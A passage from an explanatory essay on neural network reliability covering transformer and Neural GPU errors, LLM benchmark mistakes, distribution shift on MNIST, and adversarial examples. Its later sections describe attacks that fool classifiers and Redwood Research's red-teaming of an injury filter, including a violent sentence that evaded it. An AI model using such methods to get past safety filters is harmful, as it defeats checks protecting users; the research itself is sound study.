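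An older design, the LSTM, made no errors in any of 100 training runs, with a twentieth of the training examples. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads the string one symbol at a time and carries a small internal state forward, so it can store the bit until the next write. A transformer has no such state. At each "read" it assigns a weight to every earlier position in the string, and it has to put nearly all the weight on the latest write.

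Long strings make that harder. Suppose that the right position scores 5 points higher than each of the others. By the usual formula, its share of the weight among T positions is

e^5 / (e^5 + T − 1)

which is 94% for 10 positions but only 37% for 256. The rest goes to bits that the network should ignore. Liu and colleagues tried adding a term to the loss that rewards concentrated weights. This cut the errors by about a factor of ten, but some networks then concentrated on the wrong write, such as the first one in the string.

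A two-layer transformer can perform the task perfectly if someone sets its weights by hand, so the errors come from training. The training strings contain few of the difficult cases in which the last write is far back. In these strings, the chance that none of the last 100 instructions was a write is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, compared with more than a third in the sparse strings. A network that fails in such cases still gets an almost perfect average score on the training data, so training has very little to correct. Distance doesn't explain all the errors, though, because the transformers also failed on dense strings, where the last write is usually close by.

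Larger networks, longer training and more strings of the original kind all helped a little. Training on a mixture that included the hard cases, sparse and dense strings, helped far more. In 6 of 25 runs, the network then made no errors in over 300,000 predictions, which by the 3/n rule puts the error rate below about 1 in 100,000 for strings like those tested. The other 19 networks, trained in the same way, still made mistakes. Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers in total, and no other change they tried removed the errors reliably.

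### Long carries

Addition has more steps, and the answers are just as easy for people to check. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015) introduced the Neural GPU, a network that applies the same few layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs. In principle, it can use the same procedure on numbers of any length. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016), Price, Zaremba and Sutskever trained such networks on numbers of up to 20 digits and tested them on 100-digit numbers. The networks got more than 99% of random sums right, even though a single wrong digit counted as a failure.

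However, most of the decimal networks stopped working reliably when a carry had to pass through more than about six digits. In 999,999 + 1, for example, a carry passes through six. In random decimal numbers, the chance that a carry passes through k given digits is 10^(−k), so even among 100-digit sums, fewer than 1 in 100,000 contain a carry through seven. A test on random sums would almost never reveal this fault, and a network with no other fault would score better than 99.999%.

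After Price and colleagues added sums with long carries to the training data, the networks usually handled carries through 20 digits, the longest that fit into a 20-digit number, but not through 30. They had evidently learned to handle longer carries but not the general rule.

Chance also affected how long a carry the network could handle. Price and colleagues trained 1,121 copies of a decimal addition network that differed only in their random seeds, and measured how long a carry had to be before each copy failed half the time. For 94% of the copies, the limit was between 7 and 9 digits. Another 5.5% managed at least 33, and the best reached 112. They estimated very roughly that it would take 200 million attempts to find a copy that could handle 1,000 digits.

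The errors in multiplication look even stranger to a person. A network with an error rate below 1% on random 100-digit numbers could multiply 2 by 2, but failed when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One network got 38 of the 100 products of two single digits wrong when the digits were written this way. Averaging several networks could remove these errors, because networks with different seeds failed on different products with leading zeros, but all of them failed on long carries.

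*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) reports that two sets of experiments from 2024 made major advances in training transformers to add and multiply, but that none of the networks worked perfectly on numbers longer than those in training, even with simplified tasks and special training methods.

### Easy questions with the faulty ones removed

The dispute over MNIST also applies to large language models, which score about 95% on old tests of school arithmetic. People commonly attribute the remaining errors to faulty questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked this on samples from fifteen tests. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong official answers and removed questions that were contradictory,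 ambiguous or incomplete.

From 300 questions in GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, the researchers removed 26 faulty ones and corrected the answer to one more. The average number of errors per model then fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half the original errors were real. On SVAMP, a set of easier word problems, the average fell from 18.8 to 4.3. On high-school mathematics, cleaning the test removed only 5% of the errors.

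The table shows how some of the models did in January 2025. The last column combines all fourteen text-based tests.

| Model | Errors on 273 SVAMP questions | Errors on 274 GSM8K questions | Errors on 2,752 text questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, high setting (OpenAI) | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 1 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version (Anthropic) | 1 | 3 | 39 |
| GPT-4o, August version (OpenAI) | 7 | 4 | 65 |

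The best model in the study, o1, got 0.5% of these questions wrong, which is a little over two nines of reliability on material its makers considered far below its abilities. It made no errors on the four easiest sets, which have 694 questions in total. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that its error rate on such questions was probably below about 0.4%.

Some of the errors formed patterns. An earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes divided correctly, got a whole number, and then rounded it up. In one problem about school buses, it calculated 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737 and answered 738. The researchers generated more problems of this kind, and the model made the mistake on 20% of those whose right answer was a prime number. Three other models, asked which of two events happened second, named the first one more than 85% of the time. A low average error rate can thus hide small groups of questions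 on which a model usually fails. This was also true of the Neural GPU, but here nobody would have guessed in advance that prime answers would be a problem.

The counts in the table date from early 2025, and newer models have since replaced all the ones tested. György and colleagues, writing later that year, accept that new models often fix the failures people report, but point out that people have so far always found new failures of the same kind. They leave open whether the improvements are fundamental or local. A newer model's perfect score on these questions would not settle that, because the questions and answers have been public since 2025.

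### Exact learning as a goal

György and colleagues think the goal of training is part of the problem. Standard training minimises the average loss on inputs like those in the training data. For reasoning and arithmetic, they propose exact learning instead, which Dana Angluin defined in 1988. An exact learner has to find a rule that gives the right answer on every valid input, which means minimising the largest expected loss on any single input.

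György and colleagues give the example of a network trained to say whether the first of two 20-digit binary numbers is at least as large as the second. If the network instead learns to say whether the first is strictly larger, it will be wrong only when the numbers are equal, which happens in about one random pair in a million. Its accuracy is about 99.9999%, but it is wrong about every tie. More careful training can't help if the data contain no ties. They prove that with fewer than about 524,000 random pairs, any learning method has at least a one-in-four chance of failing on one of the two rules.

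A teacher who knows the rule can do much better than random sampling. For this task, at most 82 well-chosen examples are enough for one simple type of linear classifier. Similarly, with the flip-flop strings, the right examples did more than a great many ordinary ones. However, the 82 examples depend on both the rule and the learning method, and György and colleagues expect a multi-layer network to do very badly with so few.

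Another approach is to train the network to write out its steps. György and colleagues tried this on small logic puzzles, with rules such as "if frail then grumpy". In earlier experiments by others, a network trained on puzzles from one random generator did almost perfectly on them but badly on puzzles from a second generator. With written steps, a transformer trained on puzzles from the first generator had an accuracy of 1.0 on those and 0.999 on puzzles from the second. That is a great improvement, but the transformer still got about one in a thousand of these simple puzzles wrong. Standard training can even introduce errors. György and colleagues cite a case in which someone set a transformer's weights by hand to solve a logic problem perfectly, and after further training on correct examples, it no longer did.

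Ordinary training might eventually make mistakes too rare to matter in practice, as developers keep finding failures and adding data to fix them. György and colleagues concede that this is possible but argue that even unlikely mistakes are unacceptable if they could be catastrophic. Their argument is strong for catastrophic mistakes but weaker for others, since engineers accept a small, known failure rate in most components. Exactness is also hard to confirm. Checking every pair of 20-digit binary numbers would take about a trillion tests, and adding a digit to each number would quadruple that.

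The most practical objection is that a network doesn't need to add numbers itself if it can call a calculator or write a program. This objection is hard to answer for typed numbers, because an ordinary adding program handles carries of any length without training. György and colleagues agree that the approach works when the input already consists of symbols, as in board games or formal mathematics. Learning then only guides the search for a solution, and if that guidance fails, the system becomes slower but gives no wrong answers.

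When a problem comes in ordinary language, a learned component has to translate it first, and a mistake in the translation leads to a correct solution of the wrong problem. György and colleagues cite a 2025 system that translated mathematics into formal language correctly 76% of the time on familiar kinds of problems and 46% on others. A calculator also wouldn't have prevented the error about the buses, because the model divided correctly and made its mistake afterwards.

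A calculator helps even less when the digits must first be read from paper. If a machine misreads 0.1% of handwritten digits, about 2% of the totals it computes from 20 digits will be wrong, even if it adds perfectly. György and colleagues propose exact learning only for tasks with clear rules. They say that no system can, in general, answer every new input correctly when only data define the solution, as in image or speech recognition.

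## Inputs that differ from the training data

A learning curve predicts errors on new inputs only if those inputs come from the same source as the training examples. In use, the source often changes, for example when a company sends its forms to new customers or replaces its scanners. The resulting difference between the training data and the inputs a system meets in use, called distribution shift, can multiply the error rate of a network that previously made almost no mistakes. MNIST was created because of one such shift.

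### Census workers and high-school students

In 1992 the US Census Bureau and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a competition to test how well machines could read handprinted characters. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist et al., 1992) reports that 26 organisations submitted results from more than 45 systems. Entrants could train their systems on a supplied disc of characters written by 2,100 Census field workers. The systems then had to identify unlabelled characters written by 500 high-school students.

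About half of the systems got fewer than 5% of the students' digits wrong. The best got 1.56% wrong and the worst 20.72%. A person who read 10,000 of the same digits, at about two a second, got 1.57% wrong.

*Effectiveness of Feature and Classifier Algorithms in Character Recognition Systems* (Wilson, 1992) reports that most entrants' systems had error rates below 0.5% on their own training examples. The eleven systems it compares misread between 3.7% and 5.1% of the students' digits. That gap overstates the effect of the shift because it includes the usual difference between training and test error. To isolate the shift, the NIST researchers trained one type of classifier on 450 writers from one group and tested it on other writers from both groups.

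| Writers in the training data | Errors on Census workers' digits | Errors on students' digits |
|---|---|---|
| 450 Census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| 450 students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

After training on Census workers' digits, the classifier had an error rate of 1.7% on digits from other Census workers and 6.8% on students' digits. About 2 percentage points of the increase reflect harder handwriting, since the error rate on students' digits was still 3.8% after training on students. The other 3 points come from training on Census workers instead of students. Later accounts often describe the 1992 result as a rise from under 1% to about 10%, which overstates the increase for a typical entrant.

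The students' writing was more varied, so a classifier trained on it read the Census workers' digits better than one trained on the Census workers' digits read the students'. It still misread twice as many Census digits as the classifier trained on Census digits did.

Wilkinson and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference between the collections. Only 2,100 of 3,400 Census workers returned their forms, and they were probably the more motivated ones. The students filled in theirs as a short exercise in class. The program that cut the Census forms into single characters also failed much more often than the one used for the students' forms. If it failed mainly on untidy writing, the hardest Census digits would be missing from the training disc.

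The students also wrote many more sevens with a bar through the stem, as is common in Europe. Eastman Kodak entered two versions of a system that differed only in whether crossed sevens had been added to the training data. Adding them cut the error rate from 4.74% to 4.08%, or about 390 fewer errors on the 58,646 digits.

MNIST's makers removed the mismatch by mixing the two collections. Yadav and Bottou describe how the makers put digits from 250 of the students in the training set and digits from the other 250 in the test set, then added Census digits to both. An MNIST score therefore measures how well a network reads the handwriting of new people from familiar groups. This made the benchmark a fairer comparison of learning methods, but the 1992 mismatch remains a problem for a machine that has to read forms from another country. Wilkinson and colleagues advised buyers to test any system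 on data from their own application.

### Equal scores, different rules

Training rewards any feature that predicts the label in the training data. Suppose almost no 7 in the training data has a bar through it. A network could learn to treat a bar as evidence against a 7, or to ignore it. Both rules give nearly the same loss and test score on digits from the same source, but only ignoring the bar works on crossed sevens.

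The training data don't determine which of many equally accurate networks training will produce. Researchers call this underspecification, following a 2020 paper by D'Amour and colleagues. In Price and colleagues' adding networks, for example, the length of carry a network could handle depended on the random seed.

Some of the regularities a network learns are accidents of how the images were prepared. Yadav and Bottou found that a rounding error in the program that centred the MNIST digits leaves their average centre of mass half a pixel from the middle of the image. Few people would notice this offset, but training on correctly centred digits gives substantially worse results on the standard test images. The training and test images share the offset, so it normally does no harm and the test score does not reveal it. An engineer who trained a network on MNIST and then centred the incoming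 images correctly might lose accuracy in the same way.

### Corrupted digits

*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) tests larger changes by altering the 10,000 test images in 15 ways. Some alterations add random noise, blur the digits, or shift, turn, slant or resize them. Others brighten the images, cover them with artificial fog, invert a vertical stripe, or add splotches, dotted lines or zigzags. The last keeps only the outlines of the strokes.

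An ordinary convolutional network classified 99.2% of the clean images correctly but averaged 90.7% on the corrupted ones, making twelve times as many errors. (Mu and Gilmer's published average of 91.21% also counts the clean images.) Two of the alterations, shifted digits and outlines, caused more than half of the errors. Shifting alone reduced accuracy to 56%, probably because every digit in the training set is centred.

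Mu and Gilmer also tested networks designed to resist small image changes meant to cause errors. The table gives the percentage of digits that four of the networks read correctly. The second was trained on images altered in this way. The capsule network uses groups of units instead of single units, and ABS compares each image with what learned models of the ten digits can produce.

| Test images | Ordinary network | Trained on hostile changes | Capsule network | ABS |
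|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2 | 98.5 | 99.4 | 99.0 |
| Shifted | 56.3 | 60.4 | 63.7 | 50.2 |
| Outlines only | 67.2 | 80.5 | 78.5 | 62.8 |
| Zigzags added | 91.8 | 76.0 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Fog | 91.7 | 50.1 | 16.3 | 52.1 |
| Brightened | 97.3 | 10.4 | 19.7 | 98.1 |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 90.7 | 77.6 | 76.1 | 81.4 |

The four networks' accuracies on clean digits are within one percentage point of each other, and the capsule network's is the highest. On brightened digits, two of the networks classify almost all of them correctly and the other two do little better than guessing, so the clean test scores would not have helped an engineer choose between them.

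Every defence made average performance worse, though each helped with some of the corruptions. Mu and Gilmer give a likely reason for the failure on brightened images. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a network can resist small changes by treating everything above half brightness as white. Brightening or fog can push a dark background past that threshold.

Mu and Gilmer chose the types and strengths of corruption to expose the weaknesses of convolutional networks, so the twelvefold rise does not estimate the rise to expect from a digit reader in an office. They judged by eye that the digits stayed legible and that people would easily read most of the ones the networks misread.

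Training on corrupted images helps if the engineer knows which corruption to expect. When Mu and Gilmer trained the ordinary network further on a single corruption, it correctly classified about 99% of digits with that corruption. They then trained it on all but one of a larger set of 31 corruptions and tested it on the omitted one. Average accuracy on the omitted corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. Accuracy improved from 56% to 87% on shifted digits but fell from 91% to 75% on striped digits, so training on many corruptions can reduce accuracy on an unfamiliar one.

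How much this matters in use depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur. If they make up a share s of all inputs, the overall error rate is

(1 − s) × error on familiar inputs + s × error on unfamiliar inputs

The typical ensemble built by An and colleagues misclassifies 0.2% of ordinary test digits. If its error rate on corrupted digits were 9.3%, the same as that of Mu and Gilmer's ordinary network, corruption in one image out of 50 would nearly double its overall error rate. Even with no errors on uncorrupted images, its overall rate would stay below 0.1% only if no more than about one image in 90 were corrupted. Beyond a certain point, more training on ordinary digits therefore does very little to lower the overall error rate.

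### Several kinds of shift at once

A network that handles one kind of unfamiliar input well may fail on another. *Comprehensive Assessment of the Performance of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) therefore tested MNIST networks on five kinds of image: ordinary test digits, the MNIST-C corruptions, digits altered to cause errors, pictures of other things such as clothes and Japanese characters, and meaningless patterns. The networks could reject an input when their confidence was low.

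The table gives the percentage of right decisions for a small convolutional network after four kinds of training. An answer counted as right if the network gave the correct digit. A refusal counted as right if the network would otherwise have been wrong, or if the image showed no digit. Spratling set the confidence threshold so that each network answered 95% of the clean digits it classified correctly, which limits the scores on clean digits to about 95%. PixMix blends training images with altered copies and fractal patterns.

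| Training | Clean digits | Corrupted | Altered to cause errors | Other objects | Meaningless patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 68.9 | 32.6 | 82.3 | 92.7 |
| With random noise | 94.9 | 71.6 | 80.1 | 88.4 | 96.9 |
| On hostile changes | 94.9 | 75.6 | 98.1 | 76.4 | 83.3 |
| PixMix | 95.0 | 75.3 | 33.6 | 87.7 | 99.4 |

Adding random noise, a technique at least thirty years old, gave the best average, 86.4%. Training on hostile changes averaged 85.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Training on hostile changes improved the score on corrupted digits in Spratling's tests but made performance on them worse in Mu and Gilmer's. These results do not directly contradict each other, because the networks differ and Spratling also gives credit when a network refuses a digit it would have misread. No kind of training reached 76% on the corrupted digits.

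Researchers still test new designs this way. *RECAP* (2026), for example, trains only on clean digits and tests on 75 corrupted versions of the MNIST test set.

### Gradual decline or sudden failure

Lohn argues that neural networks fail far too often for safety-critical use even on familiar inputs, and that their performance declines gradually as inputs become less familiar. He therefore disputes the common description of neural networks as brittle, meaning that they work well within certain limits and break as soon as an input falls outside them.

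One study tested five standard networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, damaging each photograph in ten ways, such as blurring, darkening, adding noise or covering parts of it, and at ten strengths. Accuracy usually fell steadily as the damage increased, but under one kind of blur it levelled off well above chance. Many small patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering the same area. Some networks handled changes in brightness well, but others did not.

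Lohn did not test people on these photographs, but he cites an earlier comparison by Geirhos and colleagues in which people did better than networks on most kinds of damage, though not always by a clear margin. He also used weaker versions of two types of noise because they affected the networks more than people, which again suggests a difference between them.

For speech, Lohn compares published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system, with those for human transcribers. On one set of clearly read sentences, the system got 3.1% of the words wrong and people got 5.0% wrong. On recordings with real background noise, the error rates were 21.6% and 11.8%. Accuracy did not collapse for either, which supports Lohn's view, but the system's error rate rose sevenfold while people's rose only 2.4 times. With Indian accents, the error rates were almost equal, at about 22% to 23%. Lohn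 notes that the system's training data may have included similar accents and noise, in which case these recordings would not have been entirely new to the system.

The MNIST-C results support the view that networks are brittle, at least for the networks that could no longer read brightened digits. But they cannot show how suddenly accuracy fell, because Mu and Gilmer used only one strength of each corruption. Average accuracy can also fall smoothly even when each failure is abrupt, because the amount of blur that changes the network's answer from right to wrong may differ from one photograph to the next. An engineer can use Lohn's curves to predict how many more errors fog will cause, but not which image the network will get wrong first.

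A fall in accuracy from 99.9% to 99% is barely visible on a graph that runs from 0 to 100%, but it means ten times as many errors. Brightening the images reduced the accuracy of Mu and Gilmer's ordinary network by only two percentage points but more than tripled its error rate. A decline that is acceptable for sorting holiday photographs can still make a safety-critical system far less reliable.

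Larger networks may decline more slowly. Lohn mentions preliminary evidence from Hendrycks and colleagues that both size and pretraining (earlier training on other data) help. Spratling tested size alone on CIFAR-10, using a network with 17 times as many weights. With ordinary training, the larger network averaged 68% over the five kinds of image, compared with 63% for the smaller one, but it still made the right decision on only 3% of the photographs altered to cause errors. These results, from 2020 and 2023, do not cover the much larger pretrained models of 2025 and 2026, so they don't show how much of the gap such models close.

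Lohn proposes that certifiers should group inputs by how much they differ from the training data, estimate how often each group will occur, and set an acceptable failure rate for each. This extends the calculation for corrupted digits from two groups of inputs to several. However, the difference from the training data is hard to measure. Spratling points out that two photographs of an object from different angles can have very different pixels and still be easy to recognise, while a network may misread an image that is almost identical to one it gets right. Certifiers would also need to know how often unforeseen inputs will occur. For example, the 1992 entrants could have estimated the effect of crossed sevens only if they had known to look for them.

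## Inputs chosen to cause errors

Lohn's method of estimating how often each kind of input will occur fails if something, such as an attacker, selects inputs for their effect on the network. An adversarial example is an input chosen or altered to make a network err where a person would not. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes a convolutional network that read 99.2% of the MNIST test digits correctly. Altering each digit to mislead the network, without changing any pixel by more than 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

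The perturbation limit of 0.3 is the most that each pixel may change. A black background can turn dark grey and a white stroke light grey, but a person can still read the digit. If complete reliability means no errors on legible images, this network fell short of it, because changes within the limit caused errors on more than nine in ten of the test digits.

### Why errors lie so close to ordinary digits

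To make such an image, an attacker adapts the usual training calculation to work out how a small change in each pixel, instead of each weight, would alter the loss. The attacker then changes the pixels to raise the loss.

Small changes are enough because there are so many pixels. In a linear classifier, the preference for one digit over another is a weighted sum of 784 brightness values. Suppose all the weights have the same size w, some positive and some negative. An attacker who changes every pixel by ε, each in the harmful direction, shifts the sum by

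784 × ε × w

Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out, typically shifting the sum by √784 × ε × w, or 28 × ε × w. The chosen change therefore shifts the sum 28 times as far as noise does, ignoring the fact that a black pixel can't get darker. Deeper networks are not linear, but they often behave roughly linearly over small changes.

A similar calculation shows that errors can be very rare yet very close to typical inputs. Suppose each image consists of 784 independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A network errs whenever a certain weighted sum of these numbers exceeds 4.75. If the squares of the weights add up to 1, the sum also has a standard deviation of 1, and the network errs on about one image in a million. But a typical image is only about 4.75 units from an error, while two random images are about 40 units apart. Any error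 region that contains one in a million of these images, whatever its shape, lies within 4.75 units of at least half of them. These distances do not carry over to MNIST, because real digits are not random numbers, but the example shows that an error rate of one in a million does not guarantee that errors are far away.

The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues in which this happened to a trained network. The network had to tell which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a point was on. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million new ones, so by the 3/n rule its error rate was probably below 3 in 10 million. Yet both spheres contained points it would misclassify. Its decision boundary was an ellipsoid that, along most of its axes, lay inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one. A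 random point has a little of its length along every axis, so the effects of the axes that are too long and those that are too short cancel out. The network misclassifies a point that lies almost entirely along one faulty axis, but random sampling almost never produces such a point.

Geometry may not be the whole explanation. An image altered to mislead one network often misleads others too, which would be odd if each error were an accident of a single training run. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks use faint patterns that people overlook but that help predict the label. In one experiment, they trained a new network only on adversarial examples, such as birds altered to pass for bicycles and labelled as bicycles, so the labels looked wrong to a person. The network still did well on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have contained real information about what bicycles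 and birds look like to a network.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training adds such images to the training data. Mądry and colleagues write its goal as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its label, θ the network's weights, δ a set of pixel changes within the limit, and L the loss. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause on a given image. Training adjusts the weights to make the average of these losses as low as possible. Without the inner maximum, this is the formula for ordinary training. If the average came close to zero, allowed changes could cause errors on almost no images.

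In practice, a search approximates the maximum. For each training image, Mądry and colleagues started from a random change within the limit. At each of 40 steps, they calculated how each pixel affected the loss, moved every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raised it, and pulled back any that had gone past the limit. Then they adjusted the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image. Each of the 40 steps takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so the whole procedure takes roughly forty times as much.

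The network trained in this way read 98.8% of the unaltered test digits correctly, compared with 99.2% for the ordinary network, so it made 50% more errors on them. Its accuracy was 95.6% against an attack with one large step, 93.2% against 40 small steps, and 89.3% against 100 small steps from each of 20 starting points. All three figures are far above the earlier 6.4%. But accuracy fell with each increase in the attacker's effort, so 89.3% is only an upper limit on accuracy under the best possible attack.

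Adversarial training needs larger networks too. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against strong attacks, the networks gave the same answer to every image, though they could learn ordinary digits well. Adversarial training requires a more complicated boundary between digits, because each training image and all its allowed alterations must fall on the correct side. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, their best network classified 87.3% of images correctly when they were unaltered and 45.8% under attack.

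The limit of 0.3 is close to the largest that makes sense for this task. At 0.5 or above, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier could succeed. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports attempts to repeat the training with limits from 0.1 to 1.0, but none succeeded above 0.3. Training at 0.4 could still have worked in principle, because white pixels would stay above 0.5 brightness and black pixels below it.

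### The same defence under other measures

MNIST images contain little grey, so rounding every pixel to black or white removes most of the changes an attacker can make within a limit of 0.3. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) found that an ordinary network with rounding kept 64% accuracy under their attacks, compared with 88% for the adversarially trained network. This suggested that adversarial training might have taught the network something about brightness but little about the shapes of digits.

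To test this, Schott and colleagues tried two other limits on the attacker. The first capped the total distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, at 1.5. That is enough to turn two pixels from black to white, or to change all 784 by about 0.05. The second allowed changes of any size to at most 12 pixels. The table gives the percentage of digits that each system still read correctly despite every attack the researchers tried.

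| System | Unaltered digits | Each pixel changed by up to 0.3 | Total distance up to 1.5 | Up to 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1 | 0 | 8 | 19 |
| Ordinary network with rounding | 98.5 | 64 | 3 | 38 |
| Comparison with stored examples | 96.9 | 22 | 53 | 34 |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8 | 88 | 35 | 0 |
| ABS | 99.0 | 8 | 80 | 78 |
| ABS with rounding | 99.0 | 77 | 39 | 82 |

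The adversarially trained network did best under the limit it had trained for and worst when attackers could change a few pixels completely. Changing four pixels was enough to make it misread half the digits, compared with nine for the ordinary network. Under both limits it had not trained for, it did worse than a program that looks for the most similar stored digit.

Mądry and colleagues had tested limits on total distance themselves and reported good accuracy even at a limit of 4.5. Their attack searched for errors by following the loss, as in training. Schott and colleagues tried several attacks of that kind on the same network, and none brought its accuracy below 88%. An attack that uses only the network's answers reduced it to 37%. The high accuracy reported earlier was therefore due to a weak attack. This problem is common in such tests, and many published defences have turned out to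 work only by hiding the loss information that the usual attacks need.

Schott and colleagues proposed an alternative, ABS, which Mu and Gilmer later tested on corrupted digits. ABS has ten models, one for each digit. For each model, it searches for the image closest to the input that the model can produce, starting from the best of 8,000 random attempts, and then picks the digit with the best match. To change the answer, an attacker should have to make the image look more like another digit. Many successful attacks on ABS did produce images that a person might read either way. But its accuracy fell to 8% when every pixel could change by up to 0.3, which can add up to a total distance of 8.4. Rounding the pixel values fixed this but made ABS vulnerable again to changes with a smaller total distance.

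### Whether MNIST is solved

Schott and colleagues proposed calling MNIST solved when a network reads at least 99% of unaltered digits correctly and its adversarial examples look to people as if they could belong to either class. In 2018 they judged that no network met this standard, and they did not claim that ABS did. The robustness figures for ABS are upper limits, because its design prevents attackers from directly calculating the effect of each pixel. Schott and colleagues could prove that its answer would survive changes up to an average total distance of 0.69, while the attacks they tried needed a median of 2.3, so the true value lies between the two.

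In 2023, Spratling reported a score of 98.1% for a network trained on images altered to cause errors. This is higher than any of Schott and colleagues' scores under attack, but Spratling also counted it as a success when the network rejected a digit it would have misread.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* is more hopeful, though it cautions that the problem is not necessarily solved. It points to pictures from Mądry and colleagues in which the attacker, allowed to change the image by a total distance of about 4, erased part of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. If attacks on a network have to change the digit people see, the network is classifying digits as people do. But Schott and colleagues searched differently and found errors in the same network at a median distance of 1.4, with changes that made little sense to a person.

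The essay's stronger evidence comes from photographs. Guy Gaziv and colleagues adversarially trained networks on them, then altered pictures until the networks' answers changed. People who saw the altered pictures for up to 0.8 seconds often changed their answers in the same way. The altered pictures were a total distance of 30 from the originals, compared with about 130 between two typical photographs, and random changes of the same size had no effect on people. This suggests that adversarial training can make a network's errors more like people's. "No errors on legible images" is also a less definite standard than it seems, since a small change can sometimes alter what a person sees.

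Without an exact definition of a legible image, a defence has to assume some limit on the attacker. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR AI, divides defences into those that attackers have broken and those that nobody has seriously tried to break. At the time, FAR AI knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. MNIST may be too simple to count as a non-trivial task.

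### A filter for injuries in stories

The most reliable system alyssavance cited in her comparison of deep learning with human drivers was a text generator from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, at 99.997%. The figure comes from a project that tried to reach very high reliability in a task simple enough for people to judge. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) describes the system, which reads three sentences of a story and writes one more that must not introduce an injury to anyone. Injuries included anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, as well as illness and death.

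A language model wrote candidate sentences, and a classifier estimated the probability that each one described an injury. The system discarded any candidate with a probability above about 0.2% and tried again, up to 100 times, until the classifier accepted one. This threshold was so cautious that it rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but that barely reduced quality because the language model could write replacements. When people compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, they preferred the filtered ones 49% of the time, where 50% would have meant no loss of quality.

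To measure the failure rate, Ziegler and colleagues had people label 100,033 ordinary story continuations. The labellers found 2,447 injuries, two of which the first version of the classifier had missed. After correcting for stories in which the system would have to try many times, Ziegler and colleagues estimated that 0.003% of output sentences contained an injury, which is the source of the 99.997% figure. The 0.003% estimate is based on two errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.007%. They warn that the true uncertainty is probably larger.

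The figure is not comparable with 99.9% on MNIST. The classifier caught 99.92% of the injuries, which is about three nines. The remaining reliability came from the rarity of injuries in the stories, since only 2.4% of the continuations contained one. If a wrongly rejected sentence counted as an error, as a misread digit does, the error rate would be about 25%. High reliability was possible because only missed injuries mattered, and a wrongly rejected sentence could be replaced with little harm. A machine that reads cheques can't achieve reliability this way, because it can't replace the amount the customer wrote.

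The 99.997% figure was also measured before the adversarial training, which was the purpose of the project. Ziegler and colleagues paid people to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss, and had a language model paraphrase the successful ones. They then gave the writers a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, the researchers trained the classifier on the new examples. The table compares the classifier before and after all three rounds.

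| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated share of output sentences with an injury | 0.0030% | 0.0022% |
| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The time needed to find a failure doubled, but the failure rate on ordinary stories did not measurably change. There were two misses in each case, so only a far larger test could have detected even a halving of that rate.

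In its first post on the results, Redwood Research also estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier by random sampling would take about 30,000 labelled sentences and cost $10,000, while a writer with the tool could find one for about $8. A commenter objected that the comparison overstated the tool's benefit, since people searching without it would also do far better than random sampling. The times in the table support the objection. The tool saved about a third of the time on the original classifier, so most of the thousandfold difference comes from deliberate search.

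Another commenter had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude. The time a person needs to find one failure would have to double about twelve more times to go from 26 minutes to a full working year, and the results contain no evidence that later doublings would be as easy as the first.

The remaining failures were also worse than they had seemed. Most of the writers' examples were borderline, such as a hint that someone had died earlier. But after publication, a member of the team used the tool for about 40 minutes and got the classifier to accept a sentence that began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", which scored 0.10%, below the threshold. Redwood Research later wrote that the tone of its first post had been too positive. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the writers' attacks, which would make those attacks harder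 without making other failures rarer.

The classifier was small even for 2022, with 304 million weights, and its training data included fewer than 5,000 examples written with the tool. Redwood Research therefore did not take the result as proof that adversarial training fails. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to avoid many of the errors but not to change the situation much, because those models would also get some things wrong that people understand.

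### A Go program that loses to a weak player

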